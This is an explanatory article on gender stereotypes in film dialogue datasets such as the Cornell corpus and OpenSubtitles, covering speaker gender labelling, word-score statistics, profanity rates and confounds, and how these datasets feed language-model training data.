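# Gender stereotypes in film dialogue datasets and in the character speech generated from them

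## What are film dialogue datasets, and what counts as gender stereotyping in them?

A film dialogue corpus is a machine-readable collection of lines from film scripts or subtitles, with or without the names of the characters who speak them. Linguists study these collections to see how screenwriters imagine conversation. Engineers have used them since at least the early 2010s to build programs that produce dialogue, and subtitles were later included in the training text of large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Men have most of the lines in films, and male and female characters are often written to talk differently. A program trained on film dialogue may reproduce both patterns.

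In a scene where a driver has blocked someone's garage, a screenwriter might give a man the line "Move your damn car" and a woman the line "Sorry, could you maybe move your car?" The man's line has a mild swear word, while the woman's has an apology, a question in place of an order, and the softening "maybe". Each of these is a speech marker, a countable feature of speech that people associate with one gender. Other markers include hedges, such as "sort of", and tag questions, such as "isn't it?", which turn a statement into a request for agreement.

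Gender stereotyping means giving characters speech that follows a shared belief about how men or women talk, beyond what their situation or personality explains. A single scene can't establish that situation and personality don't explain the speech. The man may have missed a flight because of that car, and the woman may have moved in yesterday. Researchers therefore look for patterns across thousands of characters, so it matters whether a corpus records who is speaking.

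### What the main corpora record

Much of the research on gender in film speech uses the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011) built it for *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, a study only partly about gender. People unconsciously echo each other's function words. For example, they are more likely to use a preposition after hearing one. The researchers tested whether fictional characters do this too, even though the writer gains no social benefit from it, and found that they do, though less than real people on Twitter. They collected scripts from websites and matched them to the film database IMDb by a mostly automatic process. The corpus covers 617 films and 220,579 exchanges, each consisting of one utterance and the reply to it. It includes only pairs of characters with at least five exchanges, so the briefest encounters are missing. About 3,000 of the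 roughly 9,000 characters have a gender label.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee also argued that film characters are not real and that writers have little conscious control over their use of articles and prepositions, so if characters' use of these words differs by gender, the difference has to come from patterns in the scriptwriter's mind. The scripts are therefore rather good evidence of what writers expect from men and women, but poor evidence of how men and women talk.

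UC Santa Cruz's *Film Corpus 2.0* takes all its scripts from the Internet Movie Script Database website as it stood in November 2015. It has the full text of 1,068 films, and for 960 of them a program has separated the dialogue from the scene descriptions. The films are sorted by genre, and many appear under more than one. There are 579 dramas and 373 thrillers, but only 22 musicals and 13 westerns. Early work on generating character speech used this corpus, but its public description mentions no gender labels.

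*MovieSum* (Saxena and Keller, 2024) is the newest of the large script collections and has the cleanest text. It contains 2,200 English screenplays, selected from 5,639 files, for films released between 1930 and 2023. Web copies of screenplays usually lose the spacing that distinguishes character names from dialogue and stage directions, and software often makes mistakes when restoring it. Saxena and Keller therefore corrected and reformatted every script by hand in a professional screenwriting program. Studies of gendered speech depend on this correction because a misread name assigns a line to the wrong character. MovieSum was built to test how well models summarise long texts, and the paper describes no gender field. The dataset includes each film's IMDb number, so later researchers could add gender labels from the cast list.

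OpenSubtitles is far larger than any of these but records far less about its speakers. Volunteers upload subtitle files to a public website, and Lison and Tiedemann, in *OpenSubtitles2016*, turned a copy of that site into a corpus of 2.6 billion sentences in 60 languages, mainly for training translation systems. The English part covers about 106,000 films and television episodes. The corpus lists each file's genre, release year, original language and user ratings, among other things, but has no field for the speaker. Bertsch, Oh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer from Film Data* that the subtitles never state a speaker's gender and often leave out the speaker's name.

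Subtitle files do not divide the text into speaking turns. A subtitle is a block of at most two short lines that stays on screen for one to six seconds. A sentence can continue into the next block, and one block can hold three sentences. To count men's and women's swear words in such a file, a researcher must first work out who said what. A reader can sometimes infer a speaker's gender from a reply such as "Yes, ma'am". A language model may well pick up the same cue, but that is conjecture.

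Subtitles also differ from what the actors say, because subtitlers have little room and cut repetitions and signs of hesitation. In *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues*, Pilán, Prévot and colleagues (2023) counted the small signals by which a listener shows attention, agreement or confusion ("yeah", "mm-hm", "what?"). These signals appeared in 40 to 50 percent of utterances in recordings of unscripted talk, but in only 10 to 20 percent in subtitles. Screenwriters and subtitlers both contribute to this gap, and we can't separate their effects using the subtitle files alone. This is a problem for gender research because hedges and hesitations, which are prominent on most lists of speech markers, are the sort of words subtitlers drop first.

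### Why dialogue systems learned from films

Recordings of real conversation are scarce because someone has to get permission, make the recording and pay for the transcript. The collections tend to be small and limited to a few topics or tasks. Bertsch and colleagues say scripts are popular because they are cheap, easy to collect, and written to sound like people talking.

*A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) treats some of the artificiality of film dialogue as an advantage. Characters take turns and answer greetings with greetings, as people do in real conversation, but their speech is more compact, with less garbling and repetition. Film dialogue also covers many topics and settings. The survey adds that films contain characters with different intentions and relationships, so a system might learn from them to adapt its manner to different users.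 A system that can learn how a boss and a friend talk differently can also learn whatever differences screenwriters wrote between women's and men's speech.

The survey's main criticism of film text is that much of its meaning depends on context outside the text. Characters react to a gun, a photograph or something that happened an hour earlier, none of which is available to a model trained on the text. This also makes stereotyping harder to judge, because the text often omits the situation that might explain a line.

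### Subtitles in the training text of large models

The best-documented way film dialogue reaches large language models is through the Pile, a free collection of training text from the research group EleutherAI. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe assembling it from 22 sources, including the English part of OpenSubtitles. They included subtitles as a source of natural dialogue and because they hoped a model would get better at creative tasks such as screenwriting, so generating character speech was among the intended uses from the start.

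Subtitles make up only 12.98 of the Pile's 825 gibibytes, and 1.55 percent of the training text after the sources are weighted. A collection of pirated books, including fiction, makes up about 12 percent, and novels have gendered dialogue of their own. When a model trained on this mix writes a timid heroine, nobody can tell from the output alone whether she came from film dialogue. The Pile also lacks the little context that OpenSubtitles had. According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022), the compilers removed all metadata, so the model gets the lines without the year or genre.

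The datasheet lists several models trained on the Pile, including GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Jurassic-1. Few people outside the field noticed until November 2024, when The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's investigation, *There's No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI*. Reisner reported that Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg had all trained AI systems on the subtitle data, which held dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. By these counts, the "film" data is mostly television. The A.V. Club's summary of the investigation, *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts*, notes that the data includes every Best Picture nominee from 1950 to 2016 and at least 616 episodes of The Simpsons.

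Some of it is not fiction either. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) searched the same data and found hundreds of documentaries and more than a thousand episodes of news programmes and documentary series, such as the BBC's Panorama. These are a small part of some 138,000 titles, but they mean that a corpus of this kind includes the speech of real people, unlike the Cornell corpus, which consists purely of screenwriters' ideas about speech.

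There is less evidence about later models. According to the encyclopedia article *The Pile (dataset)*, the Pile had disappeared from its original site by 2024, although copies still circulated. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement meant to avoid the copyright problems. The models named in these accounts are from earlier generations. The leading models of late 2026 were probably trained on a great deal of film dialogue in some form, but that guess is based on older practice.

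### How a character gets a gender label

Scripts rarely state each character's gender, so dataset builders have to add it. The Cornell corpus took its labels from IMDb's cast lists, marking a character as male if the performer is listed as an actor and female if listed as an actress. This method works only when the script and IMDb use the same name for a character. Often they don't, which helps explain why two thirds of the characters have no label.

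In 2016 Schofield and Mehr, in *Gender-Distinguishing Features in Film Dialogue*, used first names to label characters whose gender was missing from the corpus. Their study, which found more cursing in men's lines and more polite words in women's, is the one that later work most often builds on. They took the thousand most common American baby names for boys and the thousand most common for girls. If a character's first listed name was on only one of the lists, they gave the character that list's gender. This added 1,358 labels to the 3,015 already in the corpus. They checked 100 of the new labels by hand and found 94 correct. They then estimated that the whole set was about 98 percent accurate, which holds only if every label from IMDb is right.

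Many of the mistakes seemed to involve characters whom the script calls by a surname or a job title. A policewoman called only "Jackson" would probably be labeled male. Names on both lists, or on neither, got no label, so more than half of the corpus's characters were still unlabeled.

Suppose a corpus has 200 men and 100 women, and the gender labels are wrong for 6 percent of each. Then 12 men are labeled as women and 6 women as men, so the group labeled "women" is about 11 percent male and the group labeled "men" is about 3 percent female. If the mislabeled characters talk like everyone else of their gender, any difference between the two groups shrinks to about 86 percent of its true size. Random errors like these hide differences rather than create them, and they distort the smaller group more. Errors that fall mainly on certain kinds of character are worse, because no simple correction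 removes them.

In July 2020, Schofield and Mehr added a note to the top of their own paper advising others against the name-based method. They wrote that accepting a 6 percent error rate treats misgendering as an acceptable part of analysis. The method also works worst for people with non-Western or gender-neutral names, and even an error-free version would fail to account for anyone whose gender is nonbinary, fluid or private.

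The authors had considered redoing the work with better gender labels, taken from cast lists or from pronouns in plot summaries, but decided that neither source was good enough. Cast lists give the wrong label when a performer's gender differs from the character's, as with Eddie Redmayne in *The Danish Girl*. IMDb also seemed at the time to use "actor" for everyone who did not go by "she", including people whose pronouns it did not have. Pronouns in plot summaries are unreliable because the summary may repeat a prejudice of the film or of another character. The authors apologised for the harm the paper might have caused and left it available with the warning.

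The note applies to more than the 1,358 labels it was written about. The corpus's original 3,015 labels come from the same actor and actress credits that the authors reject as a substitute, so the objection covers every study that uses the Cornell corpus's gender labels. The lopsided errors are also a statistical problem, because the characters who drop out or get the wrong label are not a random sample. But 6 wrong labels in 100, on about a third of the labelled characters, seem unlikely to create a large difference in swearing or politeness where none exists. The results are usable as a rough description of how films treat characters whom the audience takes to be men or women, but not of how they treat anyone else.

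The remaining option is hand annotation, in which someone watches the film or reads the script and notes each character's gender, with "unclear" as a possible answer. An annotator can correctly label the policewoman called Jackson, but the work is slow. The annotator also still has to judge by dress, voice and pronouns, so if a character has not told anyone in the film their gender, the label depends on the annotator's assumptions.

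### Amount, style and subject

"Gender bias in film dialogue" can refer to three separate things, and studies often slide from one to another.

One measure is how much each gender speaks. In the Cornell corpus with the added labels, 33.1 percent of characters are female. Counting lines or words would show their share of the dialogue, but not what the characters say.

Gender stereotyping can also appear in how each gender speaks, which speech markers such as swear words are used to measure. Style is easily confused with amount, because a group that talks more will tend to use more of every marker. Suppose that in a set of films men speak 67,000 words and women 33,000, and everyone swears five times per thousand words. The men utter 335 swear words and the women 165, so men do 67 percent of the swearing even though both groups swear at the same rate. A difference in style would appear as a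 difference in the profanity rate, the number of swear words per thousand words spoken.

Women can have most of the dialogue in a dataset and still speak in stereotyped ways. For *Gender Stereotypes in Film Language*, Busso and Vignozzi compiled eight British and American films, mostly romantic comedies, in which women speak 58.7 percent of the words. The keywords of the women's lines still include "thank you" and "sorry", while swearing and words like "lads" and "mate" stand out in the men's.

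The last is how characters talk about men and women, whoever is speaking. When a man calls his ex-wife hysterical, the line is male speech, but it is also talk about women. This is the only one of the three that researchers can study without knowing who the speakers are, so work on subtitles usually measures it. Bertsch and colleagues chose it partly to avoid guessing characters' genders. They say their results are more likely to reflect how characters discuss absent men and women than how characters treat each other face to face. Gao and colleagues did something similar for the Pile as a whole, looking at which adjectives and adverbs appear in the same sentence as "he" or "she". "Military" and "criminal" were more associated with "he", and "little", "married" and "sexual" with "she". These associations concern men and women as subjects of talk, so they can't be used to predict whether a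 model will make its female characters apologise more.

### Where the lists of markers come from

Most lists of the words to count go back to the American linguist Robin Lakoff, who described what she called "women's language" in 1973. She wrote that women hedge more, add tag questions to their statements, use politer forms and replace strong swear words with milder ones. She relied largely on her own intuition and the speech she heard around her, and did not count anything. Other linguists extended her list. In Busso and Vignozzi's summary of the result, women also use intensifiers such as "so", "empty" adjectives and "troubles talk", the habit of building closeness by sharing problems, while men use nonstandard and regional speech and talk in ways meant to keep status and attention.

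Computational work adopted these expectations quite directly. Schofield and Mehr cite Lakoff on hedging as their reason for testing whether the emotional strength of characters' words differs by gender.

Linguists have since rejected much of the account. How much a person hedges or swears depends on the listener, the occasion and the speaker's authority. A woman may hedge with her manager but not with her sister. Many researchers now regard the old list as a set of norms about femininity and masculinity that accounts for little of the variety in how people speak.

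A stereotype is a belief, and counting hedges in women's lines shows how closely a script follows the belief that women hedge more than men, whether or not that belief is true. To tell whether the script exaggerates, the count must be compared with recordings of real conversation.

There is also some direct evidence that people share the belief. Busso and Vignozzi took 36 lines from their eight films, removed the names and asked 22 fluent speakers of English whether a man or a woman had said each one. Most answers were right for 61 percent of the women's lines and 33 percent of the men's. Participants tended to misjudge lines that went against type, such as a woman swearing or a man talking about his feelings. Because the group was small and the lines were chosen for their stereotyped content, the test does not show how easily people could guess the speaker's gender from an ordinary film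 line. But participants could name the words they had relied on, and these matched the keywords from the corpus.

### What harm people fear

Busso and Vignozzi argue that popular films shape how people see the world and that their characters serve as role models, so stock ways of talking help keep stereotypes going. A model trained on those films could repeat the pattern in games, scripts and chatbots, in far greater quantity than any screenwriter. Bertsch and colleagues add that a model may pick up offensive language, and that applications built on it may treat social groups differently. They also note that a writer may use a stereotype as satire or to draw attention to a problem, but a model will probably learn only the association.

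These arguments are mostly about what could happen. Bertsch and colleagues define bias as anything that may lead to different treatment of two groups, "regardless of whether that difference causes harm". Showing harm would require evidence about audiences and users, which word counts can't provide.

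## How does the speech of men and women differ in film scripts?

Men speak about seven of every ten lines in film scripts. *Linguistic analysis of differences in portrayal of movie characters* (Ramakrishna, Martínez and colleagues, 2017) reports 375,711 lines of dialogue for male characters and 154,897 for female characters in 945 screenplays collected from two websites. The university's press release, *How Central are Female Characters to a Movie?* (Blumenthal, 2017), gives the totals as just over 37,000 and 15,000, apparently because a digit was dropped, but women's share is 29 percent in both sources.

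Women were also 29 percent of the characters, 2,008 out of 6,907. Men and women averaged about 77 lines each, so women had fewer lines in this corpus because there were fewer female characters. American comic books from 1938 to 1956 show the same pattern. According to *Studying Comics at Scale with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), women speak 15.7 percent of the words in these comics, but their speech balloons are as long as men's, and their share of the words follows their share of the characters drawn.

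### Who speaks, and to whom

Counting words instead of lines gives a similar result. Hannah Anderson and Matt Daniels of the website Polygraph counted the words in about 2,000 screenplays in 2016. The World Economic Forum's *New research proves what you already knew* (2016) reports that men had over 60 percent of the dialogue in more than three quarters of the films, while women had 60 percent or more in 173. Anderson and Daniels left out characters with fewer than 100 words, so *The Shawshank Redemption* counted as entirely male. TIME reported from the same data that even romantic comedies averaged 58 percent male dialogue.

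Recent counts differ on how much women's share of speaking roles has grown. Lauzen (2026), in *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World*, found that women were 38 percent of the speaking characters in the top-grossing American films of 2025, up from 28 percent in 2002 and the highest figure in the series. The USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative, which also tracks the top 100 films, put the 2025 figure at 33.6 percent and sees no clear rise since 2007, according to TheWrap's *Only One-Third of Speaking Roles in 2025's Top Films Were Women* (2026). Both studies count speaking characters, so a character with one line counts as much as the lead.

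The newest word counts come from LAist's *We did the math* (2026), which found that women spoke about a quarter of the words in that year's ten Best Picture nominees, down from a third the year before. Only three of the ten had a woman in the lead, and those three had the highest shares of words spoken by women: *Sentimental Value* (57 percent), *Hamnet* (51 percent) and *Bugonia* (44 percent). With only ten films a year, a few casting decisions can produce a drop from a third to a quarter.

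Women in films also talk mostly to men. For *You Talkin' to Me?*, Khan, Griffiths and colleagues (2026) had two students record who addresses whom in 38 screenplays, a task software still does badly when three or more people are in a scene. They could assign a gender to both speaker and listener in 2,532 turns. Of these, 40.2 percent were from men to men, 26.7 percent from men to women, 26.3 percent from women to men, and 6.7 percent from women to women.

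In Khan and colleagues' counts, men addressed 60 percent of their turns to other men, while women addressed 80 percent of theirs to men. If a speaker's gender did not affect the listener's, man-to-man turns would make up about 45 percent of the total and woman-to-woman turns about 11 percent. Both are rarer than that, and talk between men and women is more common, which contradicts the researchers' interpretation that men strongly tend to talk among themselves. One likely reason for the extra mixed-gender talk is that characters don't address themselves, so if a scene has one woman and four men, all her lines go to men.

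The researchers also looked at scenes with at least as many female as male speakers. Woman-to-woman turns rose only to 12.7 percent there, and they concluded that attention stays on the men even when women are well represented. But these scenes include every scene between one man and one woman, where all turns are between genders, and by the same counts women receive 54 percent of the turns. It does seem safe to say that women in films seldom talk to each other. Schofield and Mehr found the same in the much larger Cornell corpus, where 374 pairs of women had at least one conversation, compared with the 509 expected from women's share of the cast.

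When a man and a woman talk, they take about the same number of turns. Khan and colleagues counted 677 turns from men to women and 667 from women to men, and most scenes were fairly balanced too. They didn't count words, so one side may still have had longer speeches.

### Finding the words that differ

Pooling all the men's lines and all the women's lines in a corpus can make a film's subject look like a gender difference. If a submarine film has ten men and one woman, "torpedo" will look like a male word, although the woman may say it as often as anyone else on board. To address this, Schofield and Mehr took equal numbers of men and women from each film. They also required each character to have at least three conversations, ten utterances and 100 words, which removed 45 percent of the characters. The final sample had 552 men and 552 women. They did not equalise how much each character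 said, so talkative characters still count for more.

They ranked the words by the log-odds ratio with a prior, which measures how strongly a word favours one group of speakers. The political scientists Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn had published it in 2008 for comparing the language of conservatives and liberals. Simpler measures handle rare words badly. If men say "carburettor" three times and women never say it, the ratio between them is infinite, though three uses are almost no evidence of a difference. The prior steadies the estimate by adding imaginary uses of each word to both groups, in proportion to how common the word is in general.

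Let *m* be the number of times men say a word and *M* the total number of words men say. Let *f* and *F* be the same for women. The prior adds *a* uses of the word, out of *A* added words in all. The log-odds ratio is then

$$\delta=\ln\frac{m+a}{M+A-m-a}-\ln\frac{f+a}{F+A-f-a}$$

Each fraction is the odds of the word, its uses divided by the uses of all other words. A positive result means that men favour the word, and a negative one that women do. Dividing by the approximate standard error gives a z-score, which shows how large the difference is compared with the random variation one would expect:

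$$z=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m+a}+\frac{1}{f+a}}}$$

Suppose that in 100,000 words each, men say a word 60 times and women say it 30 times, and that the prior is 10 uses in 10,000 words. With the prior added, the men's odds are 70 to 109,930 and the women's are 40 to 109,960. The men's odds are about 1.75 times the women's, and the natural logarithm of 1.75 is 0.56. The standard error is the square root of 1/70 + 1/40, or 0.198, so z is about 2.8. Without the prior, z would be 3.1. For "carburettor", z can't be calculated without the prior, because the women's count is zero. With one imaginary use added to each side, it is about 1.2.

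Chance produces a z-score as large as 2.8 about once in 200 tries, so that score would be good evidence if a researcher tested only one word. But in a corpus of 10,000 words, chance would produce about 50 scores that large. Schofield and Mehr therefore shuffled the lines of dialogue at random between the male and female groups, recalculated every score, and repeated this 20 times. The largest score from the shuffled lines was 4.7, so they reported only words that scored higher. The word in the example would be excluded, even though men say it twice as often as women.

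Men and women may therefore use a word at different rates even if it isn't on the list. With three times as much text and the same rates of use, the example word would score about 5.2 and pass. The method detects differences more easily in common words, and it can miss a large gender difference in a rare speech marker.

The shuffling can also make the test too lenient, because it moves single lines and so breaks up the habits of individual characters. If one soldier says "sir" in every line, all his lines count as male in the real data, but the shuffled versions spread them over both groups. Shuffling whole characters would have been a stricter test, and some words only a little above 4.7 might have failed it.

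### What the men and women say

Swear words were among the words most strongly associated with male characters. Women's lines had more greetings and more uses of "please", "so" and "really", the last two as emphatic adverbs. These differences are close to the markers that linguists took from Lakoff. Her claim about hedging received less support. Schofield and Mehr tested it through the emotional strength of characters' words, but adding sentiment scores to a program that guesses a speaker's gender raised its accuracy only from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. The test was indirect, since a word such as "maybe" carries little emotion.

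Some of the clearest differences were in pronouns. Men said "she" and "her" more than women did, and women said "he" and "him" more than men did, which is a difference in what they talk about rather than in style.

Schofield and Mehr then compared whole conversations, again taking the same number of each type from every film. In conversations between men, the words that stood out most were "her" and "she", followed by "the" and "man". In conversations between women, they were "he's", "he" and "him", with "dear" and "honey" further down the list. Conversations between a man and a woman had more "feel" and "you". The researchers suggest that men and women in films tend to discuss feelings and each other when they talk together, and save talk about the opposite sex for friends of their own sex. Grammar explains part of this pattern, though, because a man talking to his partner about their relationship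 calls her "you", and calls her "she" only when he tells a friend about it.

Both men and women in the scripts talk about feelings and about people of the other gender, which doesn't fit the idea that "troubles talk" is a female habit.

### How far apart are they?

Schofield and Mehr also tested whether a program could guess characters' gender from their lines alone. The sample had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time. Logistic regression was right 72.2 percent of the time. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, reached 73.6 percent. It was tested only on characters from films left out of its training data, so it couldn't rely on the vocabulary of a particular story.

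At 73.6 percent accuracy, the program misclassifies the gender of about 26 in every 100 characters, whose lines are closer to the other gender's by its measure. Suppose each character had a single score running from typically male to typically female vocabulary, and men's and women's scores formed two bell curves of equal width. An accuracy of 73.6 percent would then mean that the curves share about 53 percent of their area. If we picked one man and one woman at random, the man would have the more "male" score about 81 percent of the time.

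This sizeable difference between the groups comes from combining thousands of small clues, and any single feature separates men and women much less. When the program used only the average length of a character's lines and words and the variety of their vocabulary, it was right 55 percent of the time, which would mean an overlap of about 90 percent. The overlap for the full vocabulary is an upper limit, because a better program might find clues that this one missed.

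The program reached 73.6 percent when given everything a character said in the film, at least 100 words and often far more, rather than single lines. Schofield and Mehr also used it to classify individual conversations as between two men, two women, or a man and a woman. It was right 38 percent of the time, little better than the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Three options are harder than two, but the short text was probably the main obstacle. Most film conversations could take place between characters of any gender.

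The result also doesn't show that men and women speak in different styles. The program could use any word to classify speakers, so its published accuracy doesn't separate how they speak from what they talk about. A woman who mentions "him" a lot may be easy to classify even if she never says "please".

### Emotional tone and subject matter

Ramakrishna and colleagues started with words that people had rated for qualities such as pleasantness, and estimated ratings for other words from how similar their contexts were. They then averaged the ratings over everything a character said. They also counted words from ready-made lists for achievement, death, religion, sex and swearing. Men and women differed on six of nine measures. Women's words were more pleasant, while men swore more, used more words about achievement and death, and used vocabulary that people learn slightly later in life. Men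 and women did not clearly differ in how much excitement their words conveyed, or in how much they talked about sex or religion.

Most of these gaps are small. On a scale from -1 to 1, the median pleasantness was 0.242 for women's words and 0.228 for men's. Achievement words made up 87 of every 10,000 words for the median man and 80 for the median woman. The gap is clearer for words about death, at 25 in 10,000 for men and 16 for women. In a sample of almost 7,000 characters, even a difference too small for any viewer to notice can be statistically significant.

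This study has no separate measure for family words, though accounts of it often add that women talk more about family, and Blumenthal's press release connects women's positive language with "family values". *A quantitative analysis of gender differences in movies using psycholinguistic normatives* (Ramakrishna, Malandrakis and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study from the same group, comes closest. It used ratings of how masculine or feminine people consider a word, from "infantry" at -0.97 to "gorgeous" at 0.96. Family words lean strongly to the feminine side of this scale, and women's lines scored as more feminine than men's in 568 films, but that doesn't show that family words caused the difference.

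Such scores depend on the topic more than the manner of speaking. One of the most masculine lines in the 2015 study is "Yeah? You and what army?", presumably because of "army". The line would get the same score if a woman said it as a taunt or a joke.

Word lists can easily mislead readers about how men's and women's speech differs. *Identifying gender bias in blockbuster movies through the lens of machine learning* (2022) took the most common nouns for each gender and removed those that appeared on both lists. The remaining nouns included "kitchen", "dress" and "sweetheart" for women, and "business", "war" and "world" for men. These examples look stereotypical, although the men's list also includes "home". Removing the shared nouns hides how much the vocabularies have in common, and a noun may be missing from one list only because it fell just short of the cutoff.

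Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, used a language model to infer characters' opinions from film scripts. The model summarised the lines and actions of 734 lead characters from 160 American films, then answered survey questions as each character. Female characters rejected statements such as "men make better political leaders than women" more firmly than male characters did, and the gap was wider than among real Americans surveyed in the same decades. The prompts never stated a character's gender, but a model can usually guess it from the name, which they included. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the answers reflect both the script and the model's existing assumptions, and they haven't yet separated the two.

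### Could something other than gender explain the differences?

Male and female characters will use different words if films put the men in shoot-outs and the women in love stories, even when the writers have no particular beliefs about how men and women talk. Genre is the easiest of these explanations to test. In the Cornell corpus, women are 20 percent of the labelled characters in war films and 29 percent in action films, but 36 percent in romances and 40 percent in horror. This imbalance could create differences when all men are compared with all women, but it can't easily explain Schofield and Mehr's results, because they took equal numbers of men and women from each film.

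The 2015 study by Ramakrishna and colleagues found that both male and female characters used more masculine language in action and crime films than in other films, and more feminine language in romances and comedies. The gap between them did not change significantly from one genre to another.

Age may also explain part of men's lead in achievement words and advanced vocabulary, since older characters in the 2017 study used more of both. Among speaking characters in the 2025 films Lauzen studied, 60 percent of the men were 40 or older, but only 27 percent of the women. Swearing declined with age, yet men in films swear more than women despite being older, so the age gap probably hides some of the gender difference in swearing. The 2017 study did not analyse age and gender together, which would have shown how much of each difference is due to age.

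Characters' occupations could explain some of the differences in their speech, since a police captain gives orders and a gangster swears, whatever their gender. Lauzen found that 75 percent of male speaking characters in 2025 had an identifiable job, compared with 63 percent of female characters, while viewers were more likely to know a woman's marital status than a man's. Men made up 62 percent of major characters who led other people and 88 percent of leaders of criminal groups. Neither Schofield and Mehr nor Ramakrishna and colleagues recorded characters' jobs, so their results don't show how a female captain talks compared with a male captain in the same film.

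There is some evidence from real offices that men and women use language differently even in the same role. *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* (2017) examined workplace emails for overt displays of power, meaning wording that presses the recipient to comply. Superiors used more of these than subordinates, but only because the male superiors did. Female superiors used no more than the people who worked for them. If screenwriters have noticed this, they may write male and female bosses differently too, but it would take film data to check.

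*Barbie* (2023) is an unusual test case because power changes hands during the story. In *'But this one was so . . . male.'*, Luo, Lok and Hsu divided the script into Barbie Land under the women, the real world, and Barbie Land after the Kens take over. They used language models to rate how strongly each word suggests being in control. In the first part, women's adjectives and adverbs, such as "powerful" and "brave", scored higher than men's. In the other two parts, that difference disappeared and men's nouns scored higher than women's. The characters' language seems to follow their position in the story. But the men have fewer than 500 words in the first part, and the film is a satire whose writers deliberately played with gendered speech, so these results can't tell us much about ordinary scripts.

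Even characters with the same job could speak differently because of their roles in the plot, since heroes make decisions and love interests react to them. In the comics study, women spoke as the hero's love interest in 12.9 percent of their balloons and men in 0.9 percent, while men spoke as an authority ten times as often as women. Ramakrishna and colleagues measured how central each film character is, using a network of who speaks with whom. Men were slightly more central, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only horror had a clear gap, with women more central, which the researchers connect with women's frequent role as victims.

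In the press release, Blumenthal writes that removing the women from most genres would hardly disturb the plot and relationships, which is a stronger claim than the paper's results support. Still, a character's centrality in a network doesn't show what role they play. A detective and a kidnapped daughter may both speak with many other characters but will have very different things to say. Schofield and Mehr's minimum of 100 words excludes only the smallest parts, so plot role remains a serious alternative explanation for much of the gap in vocabulary.

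Because women in films often address men, some of what looks like female speech may be how writers make any character speak to a man in a given situation. A good test would compare how men and women address the same character. The conversation experiment comes closest to this, and its 38 percent accuracy suggests that the combination of speaker and listener has only a slight effect on any one exchange.

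Female characters are more common in films that women write or direct. In the 2017 study, women made up 41 percent of the characters that female writers created and 28 percent of those that male writers created. Lauzen found that women were 48 percent of speaking characters in films with at least one female director and 36 percent in films that only men directed. These figures don't show that hiring a woman adds female characters to a given script, since studios may hire women for stories that are already about women.

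It is less clear whether men and women write their characters' speech differently. The 2015 study found no overall effect of the writer's gender on how masculine or feminine the dialogue was, and no sign that it changed the gap between male and female characters. In action films, women wrote more masculine dialogue than men did. But the sample had only 130 female writers and 1,217 male writers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

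Molly Ireland and James Pennebaker got a different result from 108 scripts by 73 writers. Commenting on the blog OnFiction's report of their talk (2010), Ireland explained that male writers made their male characters significantly more masculine than their female ones, while in women's scripts the difference was small and not significant. They had counted function words such as "I", "the" and "with", which the 2015 study excluded, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Both findings could be right if male and female writers give their characters similar things to talk about but differ in the function words they choose without thinking.

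Later work does little to settle this. In *Linguistic gender congruity differentially correlates with film and novel ratings*, Nalabandian and Ireland (2022) compared 521 scripts and found that women writers used somewhat more words about social life and more words such as "she" and "he", while men used more articles and prepositions. The writer's gender accounted for at most 4 percent of the variation in each category. The study analysed stage directions together with dialogue, so the differences may lie in how writers describe scenes rather than in how their characters speak. Men wrote 85 percent of the scripts in that sample and made up 89 percent of the writers in the 2017 study, so these corpora mostly record how men imagine the speech of both genders.

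## Do men swear more in films, and do films match real speech?

Male characters speak 72 percent of the swear words in popular American teen films, according to a 2009 study by Mark Callister, Dale Cressman and two colleagues at Brigham Young University. They counted the profanity in the 30 highest-grossing teen films of each decade from the 1980s to the 2000s. BYU News' *BYU Study* reports that the average film had 35 swear words in the 1980s, 25 in the 1990s and 16 in the 2000s. *Weird Science* (1985) had more than 80, while *A Cinderella Story* (2004) had two.

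Both genders often used mild words, but these made up a larger share of female characters' swearing. Male characters used proportionally more of the "seven dirty words", the strong terms that comedian George Carlin made famous as unsayable on television. All 90 films were rated G, PG or PG-13, so the count leaves out R-rated films, which usually have the most swearing.

A content analysis of prime-time entertainment on seven American networks in the 2001 season also examined who characters were speaking to. Swearing was most common when men spoke to men, followed by women speaking to men. Both men and women used mild swear words more when talking to the opposite sex, and men in leading roles swore more than men in minor ones.

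### From shares to rates

Men's share of the swearing depends partly on how much of the talking they do. Let *s* be men's share of the swear words and *d* their share of all the words spoken. Men's profanity rate divided by women's is then

$$\frac{s/d}{(1-s)/(1-d)}$$

In the 945 screenplays that Ramakrishna and colleagues studied, men had 71 percent of the lines. If men also spoke 71 percent of the words in the teen films, their profanity rate would be only about 5 percent higher than women's, even though they did 72 percent of the swearing. The two figures come from different films, and lines are not words, so this is only an illustration. The result changes a lot with men's share of the dialogue:

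| Men's share of the words | Men's profanity rate, if they do 72% of the swearing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 times women's |
| 58% (TIME's average for romantic comedies) | 1.9 times women's |
| 71% | 1.05 times women's |
| 80% | 0.64 times women's |

The television result has the same problem. In the screenplays that Khan and colleagues coded, 40 percent of the turns went from men to men, more than in any other pairing, so swearing from men to men would be the most common kind even if everyone swore at the same rate. It is more surprising that swearing from women to men came second, because women in those screenplays spoke to men about as often as men spoke to women. If television is similar, women swore more when talking to men than men did when talking to women.

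Men seem to swear at a higher rate than women in film scripts generally. They swore more in both Schofield and Mehr's word scores and Ramakrishna and colleagues' word percentages, which allow for how much each group says. But separate rates for male and female characters that could be compared with real conversation are hard to find, especially for recent films. The film data analyst Stephen Follows has searched subtitle files for a fixed list of swear words, covering 42,704 films according to OpenSubtitles, which supplied the files. However, a subtitle search can't separate men's swearing from women's.

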